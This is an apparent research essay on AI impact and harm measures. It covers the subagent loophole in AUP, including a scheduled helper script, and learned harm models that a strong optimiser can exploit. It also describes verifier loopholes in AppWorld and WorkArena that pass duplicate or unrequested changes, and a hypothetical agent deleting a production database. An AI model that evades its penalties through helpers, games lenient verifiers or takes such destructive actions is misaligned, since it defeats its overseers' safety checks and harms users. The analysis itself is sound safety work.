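Rollouts only partly close the gap. A rollout follows one assumed course of events, and the second agent can behave well in that course but differently in the real one. Inaction rollouts leave less room for this because the assumed and actual courses are the same once the first agent really does nothing.

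If the baseline is inaction from the start, the result depends on whether the measure penalizes losses or gains of ability. A penalty on losses still works in Armstrong's examples, because an agent that gives its resources to an independent helper loses the ability to use them itself. A penalty on gains mostly fails, because the helper can acquire the power to change whatever the auxiliary rewards measure, as long as it doesn't change it. The objection is therefore most serious for the part of AUP that was supposed to limit power, and less serious for measures such as relative reachability that count only losses.

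Armstrong thinks the underlying problem does not require a second agent. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower the penalty by restricting its own future choices in ways that do not change its actual plan.

One reply is that the trick gets harder as the number of auxiliary rewards grows, since the helper has to leave the agent's ability to pursue each of them unchanged. Armstrong accepts that this imposes many constraints, but answers that an intelligent agent has far more ways to satisfy them than a robot on a grid does. He adds that any useful plan is likely to incur some penalty, so using the helper only has to incur a smaller penalty than the alternatives.

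Another reply is to change the formula to penalise the agent for becoming better able to earn its own task reward. A helper that makes the agent much more successful would then increase the penalty, because success at the task is the reason for building it. But this version can miss ordinary side effects. In the four-state vase world, the task reward depends only on where the robot stands, so breaking the vase would not affect the robot's ability to earn that reward and would incur no penalty. The penalty would also still be zero whenever the agent did nothing.

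A more practical reply is that training does not produce a perfect optimiser of the penalised reward. It strengthens behaviour that scored well during training, so an agent that never came across an elaborate evasion may never use one. This is reasonable for the agents in the experiments so far, which could not have built a helper. It is less reassuring for an office agent that can write programs, because the helper could be as simple as a script scheduled for midnight, which the agent could come across without looking for a loophole. If midnight is 2,000 steps away, a discounted rollout with γ at 0.996 gives the script's effects about 0.03% of their full weight, and a nine-step rollout leaves them out.

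### Learned measures of harm

A causal definition of harm partly closes this gap. Harm depends on what happens to a person, so if a helper program empties her bank account, she is worse off than under the default, whichever program made the transfer. The agent therefore gains nothing by delegating if the causal model is accurate, the utility is right and the comparison covers whole runs. The gap returns if the comparison instead uses a default action at each step, as in the harm-averse Bellman equation, because once the helper is running, doing nothing no longer prevents the loss.

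In practice, the agent would have to learn the model and the utility, and both would contain errors. Suppose a plan earns a task reward of 1 but causes a harm of 1, and λ is 5. Its true score is 1 − 5 = −4, so the agent should do nothing. The learned model estimates the harm with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The agent goes ahead if the estimate is below 0.2, which happens about 5% of the time. If it can choose among many equally harmful plans with independent errors, it is more likely to find one with an estimate below 0.2.

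| Number of harmful plans considered | Chance that at least one looks acceptable | The same, with a safety margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 80% |

A more capable agent can search through more plans, so a model that is adequate for a weak agent may be unsafe for a strong one. Adding two standard deviations to every estimate (last column) helps a great deal at first, but it also makes the agent reject a truly harmless plan 95% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to AUP when the agent learns the attainable values. Both families therefore share this weakness, but AUP also has the subagent problem, even when its estimates are perfect.

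When the default used to measure harm is learned, the agent's behaviour can also corrupt it. If the default utility comes from what people are used to, an agent that answers customers slowly for a month makes slow answers normal, and they stop counting as harm. A default policy learned from records of the agent's own work would drift in the same way. The designer could prevent this by freezing the default before deployment, but it would then become outdated as circumstances changed.

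An agent that is unsure which causal model is right can keep several and limit the probability of harm under the worst plausible one. Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the chance of harm from some action under them is 0, 10% and 100%, respectively. The average chance is 1.9%. If the agent ignores models less likely than 5%, the worst-case chance is 10%, but with a 0.5% cutoff it is 100%. A high cutoff can exclude the true model, and a low one can stop the agent from doing anything useful. No cutoff helps if the agent's models don't include the true one, which is likely when people keep inventing new uses for the agent.

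### What general agents must know

These difficulties would matter less if capable agents already knew what their actions do, and there is a mathematical argument that they must. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps has learned a model that predicts its environment.

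Their proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Imagine offering an agent two incompatible goals: to try an action 100 times and have it succeed at most 60 times, or to have it succeed more than 60 times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the goal that it is more likely to achieve, so by varying the number 60 and watching where the choice switches, we can estimate how often the action succeeds. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

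|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With n at 201 and δ at 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of one half is at most 0.053. The result applies only to agents that plan over several steps. An agent that only cares about the immediate result of each action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

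The theorem gives reason for optimism about both families of measures, because an agent that becomes more capable, and so more dangerous, must also become better informed about consequences. Richens, Abel and colleagues suggest that supervisors could extract the agent's model and use it for safety. They note that several safety proposals, including one from 2024 by Bengio and colleagues, need an accurate predictive model to check an agent's plans or calculate harm. In their experiment, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

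But that experiment had only 20 states and 5 actions, while an office described by 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. The guarantee is also weakest for rare events, which serious accidents often are. With the same n and δ, the error for a one-in-a-thousand event is up to 0.0033, so the agent's choices could be consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.43%. To reduce the error to half the true probability, the agent would need to handle almost 8,900 subgoals in sequence.

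The theorem assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other state. Nothing is irreversible in such a world, and undiscounted relative reachability is always zero, so the theorem leaves out much of what impact measures are for. It also assumes that the agent observes everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions but keeps the first, which makes the result more relevant to language-model agents but still excludes irreversible effects. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate must be below one half, and the recovered model is less accurate.

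Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps performing well after a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. They assume that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a program labels a picture, so side effects cannot occur. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment, which is closer to what a harm measure needs.

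Even then, the agent may not know enough to calculate harm. The causal model in Richens and Everitt's theorem predicts what happens after an intervention, but those predictions are not enough to tell vase model A from model B. The theorems are therefore more useful for AUP and relative reachability than for counterfactual harm.

The case that scaling will help with values rests on language models learning from an enormous amount of human writing. A model trained on it can probably tell that a tumour matters more than a leaf, which neither relative reachability nor a set of random rewards can do. If a language model can supply a decent estimate of what people value, a harm measure's need for utilities is a smaller disadvantage than it was in 2018. But such an estimate is a learned utility, and a strong optimiser will find its errors.

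*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the form of the AUP penalty to language-model agents, replacing attainable values with scores from separate overseers.

### Counterfactual reasoning in language models

A language model can supply the causal knowledge only if it can work out what would have happened otherwise. Recent tests suggest that models do this better in some cases than in others.

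*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) examines whether models follow the three steps for calculating a counterfactual, the first of which is to infer the background factors from what happened. It scores a model's reasoning separately on whether it follows these steps and whether it calculates correctly. Larger models calculated better but were no better at inferring the background factors. Training on worked examples helped with similar problems, but on harder ones the models again skipped the inference.

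Inferring the background factors distinguishes a counterfactual from an ordinary prediction. Suppose a patient died after treatment 2, and we ask whether she would have survived untreated. A model that skips this inference would answer with the average survival rate for untreated patients. That answer is right in this example because allergy and robustness are independent, but it would be wrong whenever the death was evidence about how she would have fared untreated.

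*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes the difficulty to training data, which record what happened but not what would have happened otherwise. That is true of most records, but accident reports, court judgments and medical case reviews often discuss what would have happened if someone had acted differently, although their authors can be wrong and have no way to check.

The most recent of these tests, *The Illusion of What If* (2026), asked six leading models open-ended questions about the long-term consequences of a changed premise. All six were far from perfect, but they did better on scientific and technical questions, where stable laws govern the consequences. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first and second in both the coherence of their causal reasoning and their coverage of relevant outcomes, so performance may improve as models become more capable.

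It is unclear how much these results matter for assessing harm. An office agent usually needs to know something like whether a customer would still have her booking if the agent had not pressed a button, which it might be able to work out from a good log. It rarely needs to trace the consequences of a changed premise over decades. Scientific questions are also a poor guide to the agent's hardest cases, which concern how people would have reacted.

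### Checking for unrequested changes

Current tests of language-model agents mostly check whether the agent did its task, and some also check whether it changed anything else. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, examined how reliable these side-effect checks are. AppWorld is a set of simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena is a set of office tasks in a web browser. Both use programs called verifiers to decide whether the agent succeeded. Developers also use the verifiers' results as rewards in reinforcement learning, so training can reward side effects that a verifier misses.

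Abrich edited correct runs by hand to omit part of the work, make part of it incorrect, or add a change nobody had requested. A separate check of the stored data confirmed what each edit had done. The verifiers accepted none of the runs with missing or incorrect work, but they wrongly accepted some with unrequested changes.

In AppWorld, he repeated the last write (a command that changes stored data) in each of 48 tasks. The verifiers passed 39 of these runs. In 33 of them, the repetition added nothing to the count of changes, but in the other six it created a duplicate. In one task, the agent must send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. A run that sent one coworker the same request twice passed, because the verifier checked who received requests but not how many each person received. Three published reinforcement-learning methods train agents on these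 tasks and would give that run the maximum reward.

When the WorkArena verifier checked a form after it was submitted, it passed all 36 valid runs in which the agent had filled in an extra field. A script on the page was supposed to record such changes, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the record. Checking after every field caught many of the changes, but missed those in text fields or links to other records when the agent filled them in last.

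The AppWorld loophole was easy to close by counting the new records, which rejected all six duplicates and still passed the correct runs. But a list of checks, like a list of forbidden effects, misses changes its author didn't think of. When Abrich applied the repaired check to earlier runs by real agents, it accepted one in which the agent had also started playing music without being asked.

Because Abrich wrote the edits himself after reading the verifiers, his counts don't show how often agents make such mistakes. Other work suggests these mistakes are common. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a benchmark in which office agents took unsafe actions in 7% to 33% of runs. It also cites a 2026 paper by Li, in which leading agents repeated a write in 56% to 74% of episodes where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived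 twice.

Kovalenko and Redchych try to give agents the missing knowledge through their tools. In their test world, each tool declares whether it only calculates, reads data, changes data in a way that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible. Sending an email belongs to the last group, because nobody can make the recipient unread it. The tool also declares which data it touches and whether calling it twice has the same result as calling it once. A program can then check three rules without knowing anything about people's welfare:

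- The agent asks the user before any irreversible action.
- It never repeats a write that would create a duplicate.
- It reads the current data before changing them.

Training on examples from this world raised one small model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools that were new to it. Its tendency to request confirmation carried over less well. The model had apparently learned to do this before using certain named tools, and it lost much of the tendency when the names changed. Providing the declared effects of the new tools helped only a little.

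The declarations are a coarse impact measure that people write by hand. They replace the list of states with a few categories, which makes them usable in an office. But they treat all irreversible actions alike, as a plain unreachability penalty does. A user who has to confirm every email may also soon approve them all without reading them.

### A duplicate request and a deleted database

The dinner example is simple enough that we can apply each measure to it. Suppose three coworkers owe $30 each, and each will pay if the agent asks but will otherwise forget. A coworker who gets a second request has a 5% chance of paying again without noticing. We count a dollar as one unit of utility.

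| Measure | Penalty for the three requested messages | Extra penalty for the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Positive | Positive |
| AUP, with auxiliary rewards that depend on sent messages | Positive | Positive |
| Counterfactual harm, default: send nothing | $90 | $1.50 |
| Counterfactual harm, default: send each request once | 0 | $1.50 |
| Harm with a default utility: wealth after paying the share | 0 | $1.50 |

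Computing the impact measures requires knowing that messages can't be unsent, but nothing about the coworkers. The measures penalise wanted and unwanted messages alike, which is enough here to discourage the duplicate. If the task gives a reward of 1 and each message adds p to a penalty weighted by λ, the correct run scores 1 − 3pλ and the run with the duplicate scores 1 − 4pλ. Any positive λ below 1/(3p) makes the agent send exactly three requests, even though the verifier doesn't count them. An impact penalty could therefore compensate for a lenient verifier even if nobody has found the loophole.

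The harm measures require an estimate of how likely a coworker is to pay twice and a judgement about debt. If the default is to send nothing, collecting money that people owe counts as $90 of harm, and a harm-averse agent might refuse to ask for it. The other two defaults give a sensible answer because they already include the judgement that the coworkers should pay.

An agent may also send a duplicate because it does not know whether the first request arrived. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the request failed, repeating it raises the expected reward by 0.2, so the agent repeats it unless pλ is greater than 0.2. It would do better to check the list of sent requests first, as the third rule for tools requires.

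Suppose a coding agent, asked to clear out a test database, deletes the company's production database instead. Impact measures do well here because so many tasks need the data. AUP would give the deletion a large penalty if its auxiliary rewards came from the agent's other work, such as preparing invoices and sales reports. The penalty would be just as large if the company had asked for the deletion, for instance to comply with a privacy law. Relative reachability also depends on whether a backup exists and whether the agent can restore it. If only an administrator can restore it, the agent loses its own options even though the company will recover within hours.

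Calculating counterfactual harm requires knowing who relied on the data, what they lost and whether the data would have survived if the agent had left them alone. If 10,000 customers each lose 0.01 units of utility, the harm is 100. Using a default utility gives the same figure if the default is each customer's position before the deletion. Under that default, it would also count as harm if the agent stood by while someone else deleted the data. A rule about tools needs much less information, since it depends only on whether the command is classified as irreversible. But many coding agents can run arbitrary commands through a single tool, and no single label describes everything such a tool can do.

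None of these measures helps if the agent is certain that it is looking at the test database, because it then predicts no loss. If it has some doubt, a penalty gives it a reason to check. With a harm of 100 and λ at 5, the penalty for deleting the production database would be 500. If checking which database it is reduces task reward by 0.01, the agent checks if it thinks the chance of a mistake is above one in 50,000. Without a penalty it never checks, because its reward is the same whichever database it deletes.
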